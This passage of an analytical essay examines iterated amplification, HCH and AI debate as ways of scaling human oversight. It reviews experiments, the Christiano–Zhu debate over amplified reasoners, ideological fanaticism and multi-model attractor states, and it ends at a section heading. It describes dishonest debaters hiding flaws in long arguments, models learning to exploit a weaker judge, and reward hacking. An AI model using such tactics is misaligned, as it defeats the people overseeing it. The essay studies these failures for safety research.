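A tree of workers could supply two billion years of thought in relatively few levels, because the number of workers grows so quickly with each level. If each worker thinks for one hour, that much thought takes about 17.5 trillion workers. When everyone has two helpers, a tree with 44 levels is large enough, since 2⁴⁴ − 1 is about 17.6 trillion. So 44 perfect rounds of training would be enough, if people could divide the work perfectly.

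The ratios are guesses, and IQ tests can't measure a score as rare as 180, which about one person in 20 million would have. But the exact numbers hardly matter. If each ratio were 1,000 instead of 100, the total would be two trillion years, and the tree would need only ten more levels. The argument does require the ratios to be finite. If there is some idea that a person with an IQ of 120 could never grasp, extra time won't help. The history of mathematics doesn't settle this, because it involved many people who taught and corrected one another. One person thinking alone might stay stuck for a million years.

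Fermat's last theorem is also a very favourable example, because checking a proof is mechanical. A patient clerk could prove the theorem by writing out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each one was a valid proof, though this would take absurdly long. A clerk who used the same method to find out whether insects matter morally would eventually write down the right argument, but would have no mechanical way to recognise it.

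The calculation is also about one person who lives for two billion years, whereas a tree consists of people who each start fresh. Defenders of factored cognition point out that a long-lived thinker works in pieces too, since each hour of their thinking starts from where the last one ended. But after a century of mathematics, that thinker would have habits and a sense of which approaches look promising, and it isn't clear that they could put these into a message.

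### What a small worker may miss

Some tasks seem to depend on intuition rather than steps. Zhu replies that many of them divide better than people expect. A tree of workers can play Go by searching through possible moves, and it can recognise a cat by asking about the ears and whiskers. Dai's example of translation is harder to divide. Christiano answered that at some point workers may have to rely on a statistical pattern, that X commonly leads to Y, without being able to break it down further. This is a significant concession, because someone who reads a tree's reasoning can follow an argument but can't check a pattern without the data behind it.

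One objection is that some tasks need years of accumulated knowledge. Christiano's main reply is strong HCH, in which workers share a large memory. Zhu compares these workers to ants in a colony, who carry out a larger system's thinking without understanding it. This makes the system more powerful but loses part of the tree's appeal, which was that people understood what they were doing. Whether people can divide every important task without in effect building an aligned AI "out of human transistors" is on Zhu's list of open problems.

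An insight may also require someone to consider several facts at once. Suppose a shared memory contains 1,000 facts, and the answer is obvious to anyone who considers the right two together. There are 499,500 pairs, so a tree can give each pair to a different worker. If the answer takes five facts, there are about 8 trillion combinations. A tree could in principle try them all, but a mathematician who knew the subject might see the connection in an afternoon. Good guidance about where to look would save nearly all of this work, but somebody has to supply it, and it may be the kind of intuition that is hard to divide.

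Critics accept that people can divide some problems, since assembly lines and markets do it every day, but they doubt that people can divide nearly all of them. Alignment research contains many subproblems, and a single one that can't be divided could stop the whole project.

Christiano and colleagues think critics set too high a standard for dividing the work. The division can be inefficient, and the copies of the model can work at different times. If ten copies together do even 10% better than one, the next model has something to learn. Fifty such gains would multiply ability by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. But a 10% loss in each distillation would more than cancel these gains.

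They also expect copies to be easier to organise than employees, because copies have no rival careers to protect. That should remove many of the problems of large companies, though perhaps not all. One critic reported that start-ups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing still had a lot of trouble coordinating, partly because it is hard to know how much someone else's work costs or is worth.

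### Early experiments

When OpenAI announced the method in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), it stated its assumptions that people can divide a task into clear smaller parts and can do the smallest parts themselves. For example, someone protecting a computer network could ask separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. One of the smallest parts would be deciding whether a single line in a log file looked suspicious.

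Christiano and colleagues' first experiments used much simpler problems. A small model had to:

- apply a reshuffling of 64 items up to 64 times and say where an item ended up
- work out the value of a variable from a list of 64 definitions
- add up the values of a function over all inputs matching a pattern
- find the shortest path between two points in a network
- find which label belonged to a connected group of points

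A hand-written program divided the questions in place of the person. For instance, it split the question of where an item goes after 20 reshuffles into where it goes after the first ten and where it goes from that position after ten more. A second model learned to imitate these divisions from 6,000 to 24,000 examples, depending on the task. Ordinary supervised training, in which the model sees the correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned the tasks almost as well without the correct answers, but took modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question.

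So a model could learn from a team that included copies of itself without the process collapsing, which wasn't obvious in advance. But the researchers already knew how to divide every problem. The experiments tested whether amplification works when division is possible, and Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

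The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Other participants, who hadn't read the review, each judged single steps without seeing the rest. An argument passed only if every step passed.

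Participants who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. Across 49 claims and 2,722 judgments, accuracy was 55% for the bare claim, 65% when participants also saw quotations, and 69% when the argument had an extra level of smaller claims. These figures come from the best settings that kept false alarms low, which Ought chose after seeing the results. Other settings brought the 69% down to 55%, and Ought couldn't tell whether the extra level had helped.

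One mistake involved a false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The review called them "rich kids" and "brats", which made the claim look plausible. Details spread through the review showed that they were adults, but no short quotation did. Judges also had trouble noticing when an argument lacked necessary evidence, because everything they were shown looked fine.

Requiring every step to pass makes larger arguments harder to approve. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, a sound argument with four steps passes 66% of the time, but one with 50 steps passes only 0.5% of the time. Ought hoped that deeper trees would eventually help people judge whole collections of books, but judges would have to be far more reliable at each step for that to work.

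In 2021, OpenAI tried a similar division on a realistic task, using the language model GPT-3 to summarise books. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. People could judge each stage without reading the book. The final summaries were as good as human ones for about 5% of books, and they often read more like lists of events than coherent accounts. This weakness is natural when the work is divided this way, because a small detail in chapter 2 may turn out to explain the ending, and a worker who sees only chapter 2 has no reason to mention it.

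### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Debate is closely related to amplification. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question in front of a human judge. They break an argument into parts and move to a part they disagree about, repeating this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole argument, because the honest debater is supposed to point out the flaw.

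Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people tried debate on physics problems in 2020, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which nearly every step was true. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could only say that each step had a small chance of error, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

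They give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody knows. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to do much of the work of finding the factors to say which. A judge would probably see through this trick, but honest and dishonest arguments looked much more alike in the physics debates.

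Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps has a 1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw or if its conclusion would hold despite a few flaws. They thought this might seriously limit amplification as well as debate, since a person can divide a question into subquestions that the helpers can't answer reliably.

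Expert intuition can be hard to divide into small steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often right to be 90% confident in something without being able to give an argument a layperson could check. The experts may have learned concepts from thousands of cases, and explaining their judgment without those concepts may take an enormously long argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty for AI systems, whose reasoning may be short in their own terms but far too long to write out in steps that people can judge.

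Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a partial solution. One system, the prover, divides its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each claim is true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither system can find anything wrong with the probabilities, the estimator wins.

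Suppose an argument depends on 100 independent claims all being true, and the prover has hidden one false claim among them without knowing which it is. The estimator gives each claim a 99% probability, so the whole argument is only 37% likely to hold (0.99¹⁰⁰). To win, the prover would have to show that some of these estimates are too low, but it can't do this reliably without knowing where the flaw is.

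An honest prover could have trouble with the same argument. If each probability were 99.9%, the argument would be 90% likely, so the outcome depends on differences of less than one percentage point in each probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes like this don't affect its conclusion. They proved that, under their assumptions, an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without using much more computation. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

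This safeguard is useful for philosophy, but limited. The protocol would rightly treat a long chain of subtle ethical steps as unreliable. But the main results cover questions where the correct answer, whichever it is, has a proof that someone could check with the help of human judgment. Questions about insects may have no such proof either way. And if people misjudge the simplest ethical claims, the theorem doesn't correct the error.

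### Newer tests with people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people as judges. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject. The share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Weighted votes among several judges were more accurate still, rising from 45.8% to 65.3% correct. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might defend either answer, didn't help.

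Debate therefore helped people overcome false beliefs, which is important for oversight. However, 57.6% isn't far above the 50% that guessing would give, and these questions had known answers. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could have been chance. How well AI judges do matters for amplification because AI systems would do most of the overseeing in later rounds.

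Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test of division in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. A Gemini model divided each question into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about and left the others to a person. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it.

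Despite that small gain, the results are worrying, because people agreed with Gemini more often, including when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, and rose by 11.5 points on questions it got right. The study compared groups but didn't establish that the help caused the difference. It also didn't really test people doing small pieces of work. In one set of questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. But the person in charge of an amplified team would be in much the same position, and couldn't correct the helpers' mistakes while deferring to them.

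*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a different way to divide the work. People choose or rank options in a tree of small decisions, and an AI system carries their preferences forward, so that someone without expertise can guide a complicated project. This suits cases where users are the authority on what they want, but it is less helpful when people also want to know whether their preferences are mistaken, as in ethics.

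### AI systems that delegate to copies of themselves

A model that can solve a problem as a whole may do much worse when it has to divide the work. In *DAR* (2026), researchers gave models problems about applying rules and had each model delegate work to copies of itself. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 12.5% on a set of airline problems, and from 69.2% to 11.4% on a set that required numerical answers. On yes-or-no questions, its accuracy stayed about the same, and a weaker model's rose from 59.1% to 69.7%.

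Developers can train models to delegate. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning when to delegate, how to describe a subtask and how to combine the results. But most of the subtasks were smaller versions of the original task, and the paper leaves open how to train a model to delegate different kinds of work on open-ended problems. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), the model that delegates a subtask also writes down, before the work starts, how it will grade the result. Untrained models wrote poor grading standards. Training on the grades helped most when subtasks depended on one another and added little when they were nearly independent.

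The most extreme success with small steps is a puzzle whose steps were known in advance. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million. They gave each move to a separate call of a fairly small model and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

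1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose p is 99%. A model working without votes would probably make a mistake within the first few hundred moves. Requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives about 99%. Ought's judges would have benefited greatly from this reliability. But voting can't correct an error that the copies share. Meyerson and colleagues also left open how to discover the steps, and in philosophy people often don't know what the next step is.

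### Do the successes in mathematics carry over?

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and a computer has checked the proof. If every agent worked the whole time, their work adds up to about 880,000 hours, or 100 years of thought. In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, which a team of agents found with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

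These results are strong evidence against the view that large teams can't do deep and original work. They are weaker evidence for Christiano's claim, because the agents were individually capable mathematicians, not workers who could only take small steps. The source of the main idea for the Navier–Stokes proof is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If a person supplied the central insight, the agents' success is weaker evidence that a team can find one.

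A team working on mathematics can also succeed even if almost all its attempts fail. If each of 10,000 attempts has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and a proof checker will pick it out. Now suppose the attempts are philosophical arguments, and the judge accepts every good argument but also 1% of the bad ones. If one of the 10,000 arguments is good, the judge accepts it along with about 100 bad ones, so a randomly chosen accepted argument has about a 1% chance of being good. A larger team doesn't improve those odds, because it produces more bad arguments too.

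Some parts of philosophy should still divide well. To decide how much insects matter, some workers could study their nervous systems, others their behaviour, and others what each theory of consciousness implies about them. Workers could also look for contradictions and counterexamples, which are often easier to check than to find. But somebody has to decide how much weight each theory deserves and whether pleasure and pain are what matters. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about comparing two designs for a city's transport system, where workers can estimate costs and passenger numbers separately but combining the answers takes value judgments. They hope the model will learn these judgments from the person who does the combining, so that person's judgment limits how good the answers to such questions can be.

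### What laboratories use today

Leading laboratories use many parts of the method, but none appears to have described training its main models by the full cycle of human-led amplification and distillation. In 2018, OpenAI planned to use real people in place of the hand-written program from the first experiments, and the book summaries were a step in that direction. Developers now routinely use distillation to train fast models on the output of slower ones. Many also use AI systems to judge answers. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and compares answers using written principles. Like amplification, this extends human supervision, but it doesn't require dividing hard questions into easier ones.

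Training by debate is still mainly a research topic. Carro and colleagues cite two results from 2026. In one, models trained by debate did less reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what their developers wanted) than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. In the other, training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

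Agents that delegate to copies of themselves are the closest thing to amplification in everyday use. But developers build them mostly to get more work done, and a team of agents that can do more work isn't necessarily better at noticing errors in it.

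## Would a greatly amplified reasoner correct its own errors?

After fifty perfect rounds of iterated amplification with two helpers per person, a model would be imitating the work of about a quadrillion people (2⁵⁰ − 1). In April 2018, Zhu asked what would happen if a button could instantly make any one person you name a quadrillion times more powerful. He left the details open, but the person might think much faster, become more intelligent and gain enough resources to easily overpower the rest of the world. If the whole increase went into speed, they would do about 32 million years of thinking every second.

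Zhu asked readers how many living people could safely be given great power. He suspected that their answers would explain much of the disagreement about AI safety. Readers who think many people would use the power well will probably also trust safety methods based on machine learning, while those who think almost nobody would are more likely to want a theory of good reasoning first.

### What could go wrong

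Zhu worried that even a person who cared about humanity might get stuck in an epistemic pit. He didn't expect greater intelligence to make someone more rational or better at philosophy. Ordinary people have to live with others who disagree with them, and sometimes learn from them, but someone who controls the world has much less reason to listen. Zhu thought humanity had avoided any obvious permanent pit because no single ideology had ever clearly dominated the world.

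Zhu also worried about irreversible acts. Some, like genocide, are obviously terrible. But an amplified person might also reorganise society in a way that left everyone stuck in a bad situation, or build a superintelligent AI system without appreciating the risks. Zhu considered building such a system the most disastrous of these acts and the least obviously so, since the person might sincerely be trying to help.

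Zhu guessed that fewer than 100 living people, or fewer than one in 76 million, would have a better than even chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe. He held this view weakly, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true number was below ten, or even zero.

### Could so few people be safe?

Christiano asked Zhu to compare an amplified person with the world as it is. If the world tends to reach good answers eventually, the person could do well by respecting whatever leads it there. If the world doesn't, leaving the button alone isn't safe either. Christiano also asked why ordinary people could solve agent foundations if a superintelligent person couldn't.

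Zhu agreed that amplifying the hundredth-best candidate would probably be better than continuing on the current path, because he was pessimistic about that path too. But he expected the thousandth-best to lead the world to disaster. He thought that if any religious leader gained this much power, the chance of the whole world staying religious forever was more than 50%.

Christiano then considered how the world makes philosophical progress now. Many people may produce ideas while others recognise the best ones, better ideas may win out even if nobody can recognise them, or progress may depend on new generations growing up with fewer fixed beliefs. For each explanation, he thought more than 10% of people would accept it and use their power accordingly. They could, for example, create many new thinkers, or bring up the next generation in safety and then hand over power. He also thought more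 than 1% would let the world go on deliberating as it does now, while preventing disasters like nuclear war.

Christiano has the stronger argument on this step. One per cent of the world's population in 2018 was about 76 million people, or 760,000 times Zhu's upper limit. Even if only one in a hundred of them managed to do what they intended, there would still be 760,000 safe choices.

However, his argument is mostly about what people would intend, and they would have to stick to those intentions for as long as they held the power. Suppose someone who means to leave the world alone has a 0.1% chance each year of making an irreversible mistake. After about 700 years, they will more likely than not have made one. They could give the power away sooner, but then they would have to choose who got it and under what rules.

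Asked why an amplified person couldn't make the same philosophical progress as other people, Zhu replied that they might, and that this would be just as good. But he wouldn't trust them to make enough progress unless they started with a strong enough grasp of philosophy. This is a reasonable worry about one person thinking alone, but it doesn't fully answer Christiano. If humanity has a good enough start and most individuals don't, that is presumably because people correct one another, and an amplified person could let people continue to do that.

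Other commenters gave Zhu's side better arguments. One pointed out that ordinary philosophical progress has a record of working, though slowly and with reversals, while nobody has tried the alternative. Another thought the main difficulty was telling in advance whether someone had a good enough start. This matters even if Christiano is right that at least 1% of people do. If the figure were exactly 1%, a person chosen at random would be unsafe 99 times out of 100.

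The commenter also suggested preparing the person first, perhaps with a five-minute lecture on the danger of permanently fixing their present values. The commenter thought it would matter, too, whether the most prominent option on the person's control panel was to find out what they would think after more reflection or to turn everything into their favourite thing. Zhu doubted that a lecture would help much, since people had already tried short lectures on the dangers of superintelligence. He expected most people who chose to reflect to get stuck in error without realising it.

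Christiano's defence depends on the amplified person keeping other people around who can disagree with them. HCH has no such people, because every worker in it is a copy of the same person.

### Bad values or bad reasoning

The commenter who proposed the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" thought the button combined two worries. An amplified person might do harm because they are selfish or cruel, or because they make decisions badly. The commenter thought amplification might well fix bad decision-making but was unlikely to fix bad values.

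Zhu didn't think anyone could separate the two. He described a man who acts selfishly because he believes everyone else is selfish. Other people respond in kind, which seems to prove him right. If he understood that his own behavior was causing theirs, he might try being generous, find that people returned his generosity, and stop being selfish. Zhu expected amplification to improve the man's reasoning, but perhaps not enough for him to understand this, especially if he believed his values could never change.

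The commenter replied that other minds may not work this way. A paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, could reason perfectly without ever wanting anything else. We might say it was in a pit, but it wouldn't be wrong about any facts. Readers had a similar disagreement about slavery. One said that people who accepted it had different values and weren't mistaken about the facts. Another thought that learning to recognise the fear in an enslaved person's eyes would give people new information that would change how they behaved.

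It can be very hard to tell which kind of error someone has made. Suppose a teenager wants to kill everyone. If he wants this only because he believes the moon is made of green cheese, he has made a factual mistake that someone can correct. If his wish doesn't depend on any such belief, we could see whether arguments change his mind, but a skilled enough persuader might be able to talk him into anything. We could also ask whether he would regret it later, but a person who rewired their own brain to care only about paperclips wouldn't regret doing so.

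Zhu is right that better reasoning sometimes changes people's values, though his example doesn't show that it always would. The distinction between faulty reasoning and different values matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A better theory of reasoning might help if an amplified person ignores insects because of a bad argument, but it won't if they understand every argument and still don't care.

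### Improving one's reasoning first

An amplified person could put off every other decision and work only on becoming a better reasoner. Zhu thought this might be enough to make someone safe before they were fully competent. The person would work out an exact account of good reasoning, then create a successor guaranteed to satisfy it. Even a paperclip maximiser would have reason to do this, since serious errors in its successor's reasoning could undermine its goal. But Zhu didn't think a superintelligence would necessarily recognise the need in time.

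He wasn't sure it made sense for a person to do nothing but improve their reasoning. It might if the work took a few seconds. If it took much longer, the person might have to deal with a nuclear threat or an engineered virus. They might decide that only a more powerful AI system could save them, and build one before they had learned how to do it safely.

This objection is weak against the button, because the person can overpower any rival and might do millions of years of thinking before anyone else could react. It is much stronger in the real world, where several companies and countries are developing AI at once and none can safely assume the others will wait.

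Even with extra time, the person has to use their present reasoning to decide which changes to it are improvements. So someone convinced by a bad argument about insects may adopt new rules of reasoning that make the argument look even better.

Long isolation could also make things worse. One commenter expected everyone, including themselves, to go crazy from solitude, so they could name no one who would be safe. If the person were guaranteed to stay sane and became more intelligent as well as faster, the commenter thought about 90% of adults would be good at achieving their goals, though those goals might include a permanent dictatorship. The commenter was willing to call reflection successful whatever goals the person eventually settled on, while Zhu thought a person could reflect for a long time and still miss what they really valued.

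### Telling a pit from a correct conclusion

Another reader asked how anyone would know if humanity were already in an epistemic pit. People also hold on to correct conclusions for a long time, so persistence alone doesn't show that a conclusion is wrong. Zhu replied that he wanted the research because it would be great to have sound principles for telling pits from correct conclusions. He thought humanity was already in several pits. His example was that almost nobody has reached Buddhist enlightenment, which he believes contains important knowledge that is hard to put into words. But a sceptic could just as easily say that Zhu's belief in enlightenment is the pit, and they have no agreed test for settling the disagreement.

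A commenter imagined going back to 1600 to argue against slavery. Even if the visitor proved that people in the future would reject slavery, listeners might take this as evidence that morals would decline. The commenter wondered what use the concept of a pit was if nobody could apply it to their own time.

People are more likely to stay wrong if nobody can safely contradict them, and an outsider doesn't need to know who is right to check whether it is safe to disagree. This check is useful for comparing situations, even if it can't identify particular false beliefs, and it is more practical than the logical induction criterion.

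### What fanatics do with power

History offers some evidence about powerful people whom no one could contradict. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) defines ideological fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, had a slogan saying that their organisation could not make mistakes. The essay finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, counting only deliberate mass killing. Those ten atrocities account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in all the events large enough for the essay to include.

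Fanatics treat doubt as a kind of betrayal, so they resist further reflection and try to make their present values permanent. The essay argues that some fanatics might endorse the same values even after ideal reflection, and that AI systems that faithfully do what fanatical operators want are therefore a serious danger.

The researcher David Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, finds it plausible that some fanatics would regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil. This supports Zhu's example of the religious leader. Even with superintelligent advisers, such a leader might keep a clearly false belief and use AI to make reality fit it. A comment in the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power for its own sake and could in principle remain open to reflection and compromise. So a person with bad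 motives may be easier to correct than one who is certain of being good.

The way fanatical regimes ended is also worrying. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China gave up many of Stalin's and Mao's worst policies only after the two men died. Someone a quadrillion times more powerful than everyone else would have no enemy who could defeat them, and might not die.

But the evidence doesn't support Zhu's number. The essay estimates that at least hundreds of millions of people hold fanatical views. Even if a billion did, about seven people in eight would not be fanatics, and Christiano's argument requires only that one person in a hundred be safe. The essay also says that many fanatics are capable of reform.

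Its survey of 1,084 people suggests that dangerous attitudes are common but not universal. The researchers counted people who agreed that humanity should create hell if it didn't exist, wanted evil people to suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. The share was 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. If the samples were equal, each country had roughly 180 respondents, so each figure could easily be off by several percentage points. People may also answer such questions more harshly than they would act if they had the power.

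Fanatical leaders are a poor sample of humanity because they had to fight their way to power, while the button could pick a gentle and uncertain person. But certainty also exists outside the movements most people would call fanatical. A commenter criticizing *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western governments encouraged, and argues that danger can also come from people who hold confident, apparently rational worldviews and see themselves as benevolent. Such a person might seem like one of the safest choices for amplification.

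### What models do when left to themselves

The commenter who distinguished values from reasoning also doubted that intuitions about amplified people would carry over to AI. People rely on their knowledge of human psychology when they imagine pressing the button, and a trained model may be quite different from a person. The intuitions do apply to HCH, because it consists entirely of a person's reasoning, but looking at models is a better way to judge how a model would behave.

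In May 2025, Anthropic reported that when it connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and told them to do whatever they wanted, the conversations almost always turned to consciousness. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity and elaborate thanks, often with Sanskrit, emojis or empty messages. One of 200 conversations contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning an end state that conversations repeatedly drift into, and said it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

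The same drift occurred within 50 turns in about 13% of tests that gave the model a specific task or role. In one, an auditor tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the model went from planning a criminal network to writing Buddhist-sounding verse about a gateless gate. The drift interrupted something harmful in this case, but it could just as easily interrupt useful work.

One possible explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates whatever the other has just expressed. If every turn made a tendency 10% stronger, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns (1.1³⁰). Ko and Geiping mention this explanation in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) but say that the phenomenon is still poorly understood.

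Different models drift into different patterns of conversation. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026) describes a project in which pairs of models talked for 30 turns. GPT-5.2 kept designing procedures and frameworks. When the researcher forbade this, the conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the two copies had built a branching system for choosing a ten-minute task. OLMo, an open model, had no single end state, and Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. The tests used only about five starting prompts per model.

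A model can correctly point out that it is repeating itself and still fail to stop, as happened in one conversation in that project. A Claude Sonnet model and Grok, a model from xAI, invented an imaginary colour and wrote solemn vows to honour it. Sonnet then said that they seemed to be stuck repeating their own ideas and suggested stopping. Grok agreed in the same mystical style, and the two went on to exchange nearly identical lines of symbols.

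However, these models could not end the conversation, and two people forced to keep talking after saying goodbye might also start repeating themselves. When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 end the conversation at any point, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the mystical stage. Some of the loops may therefore come from the experiment's setup rather than from how the models reason.

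Ko and Geiping avoided part of this problem by giving models something to argue about. Pairs of models debated 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns each, and the researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style. Copies of the same model tended to finish with replies whose numbers fell in a region characteristic of that model, even when they had no assigned sides or when the researchers repeated the debate.

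Ko and Geiping's main measure of how distinct these regions are is less informative than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the formula always gives a score above 1 if the replies vary at all, and two identical sets of replies would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The plotted conversations are better evidence of separation because they start together and move apart.

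When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each moved towards the other's usual end region. Claude Haiku had a strong influence on its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This gives some support to Christiano's idea of keeping independent thinkers around, since changing the partner changes where a conversation ends. But the experiment gives no evidence that the more influential model was more correct.

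Newer training also changes the end states. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's later tests, reports that Claude Sonnet 4's most common subject was consciousness, in about 72% of conversations. Claude Opus 4.6's was whether the models were merely performing, in about 46%. *Section 7*, from the same notes, reports that 55% of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself, rather than in bliss or strings of emojis. Coherent loops are less strange but can be harder to recognise as a problem.

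Agents with a memory and no assigned task do better than this in some ways. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each and told them they could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent left itself a note at the end of each one. All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 became practical projects, while all three with Claude Opus 4.1 became philosophical inquiries into the agent's own nature.

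Some agents corrected themselves. One o3 agent invented an algorithm based on the behaviour of ants, worked through its code step by step without being able to run it, and found four bugs. A Gemini agent wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. It made its next prediction less specific, but also decided that the failure was consistent with its nature, so it kept the theory it was testing.

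In philosophy, the clearest correction came from a person, the human operator of a Claude Opus 4.1 agent. The agent had linked its own nature to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof. When the operator challenged this, the agent conceded that it tended to prefer attractive connections to rigorous ones. It then turned to more scientific ideas, but by the last cycles it was drawing large conclusions about meaning and mortality from a passing remark by the operator.

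The models also disagreed about whether these agents had any experience. Szeider had each model rate all 18 records on a ten-point scale, and some records got scores ranging from 1 to 9. At least some of the models must have been badly wrong, and more runs of the same models wouldn't show which.

None of these experiments amplified the models, whose abilities stayed fixed. They received little new information, and the runs stopped after a few dozen turns or ten cycles. The models' end states may also reflect writing habits rather than beliefs they would act on. Large groups of agents can stay on task for days when they have a clear goal and a way to check progress, as the 88-hour effort on the Navier–Stokes problem showed. But an amplified reasoner working on ethics would have no proof checker, so it would need people like Szeider's operator to challenge it, and they would have to understand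 its arguments well enough to know when to object.

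## What current models show about learned philosophical skill

Zhu expected skill in philosophy to come with general reasoning ability, and Dai doubted it. Neither could test this in 2018, but language models have since become very good at mathematics and coding. If Zhu was right, their philosophy should also have improved. This is hard to check because people have to grade the philosophy, and their judgment may be poor.

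### The grading problem

Philosophy has no equivalent of a proof assistant, so a model can score well by being persuasive even when it is wrong. Suppose judges approve of careful, correct arguments 70% of the time and of polished, mistaken ones 75% of the time. Training on their approval will favour the mistaken arguments, and a test graded by similar judges will show this as progress.

People can find an AI system persuasive without thinking it especially reliable. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated human and AI advisers on seven-point scales. When the advisers' helpfulness was mixed, participants rated both kinds equally incorrect (4.0 on average) but found the AI advisers more persuasive (5.3, compared with 4.4 for the humans). *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025)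 describes an experiment in which people considered whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT's advice influenced them whether or not it came with an argument.

Expert judges can help, at least in fields with shared standards. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports a test in which 16 American law professors wrote and answered questions about contract law, then compared answers without knowing which ones came from language models. In 2,918 comparisons between a professor's answer and a model's, they preferred the model's about 75% of the time. They also flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of the professors'. Philosophers lack the broad agreement these professors had about what makes an answer good.

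Replacing the human judges with AI ones adds another source of error. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open models on judging which of two arguments was better. The best model's agreement with people was 0.493, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

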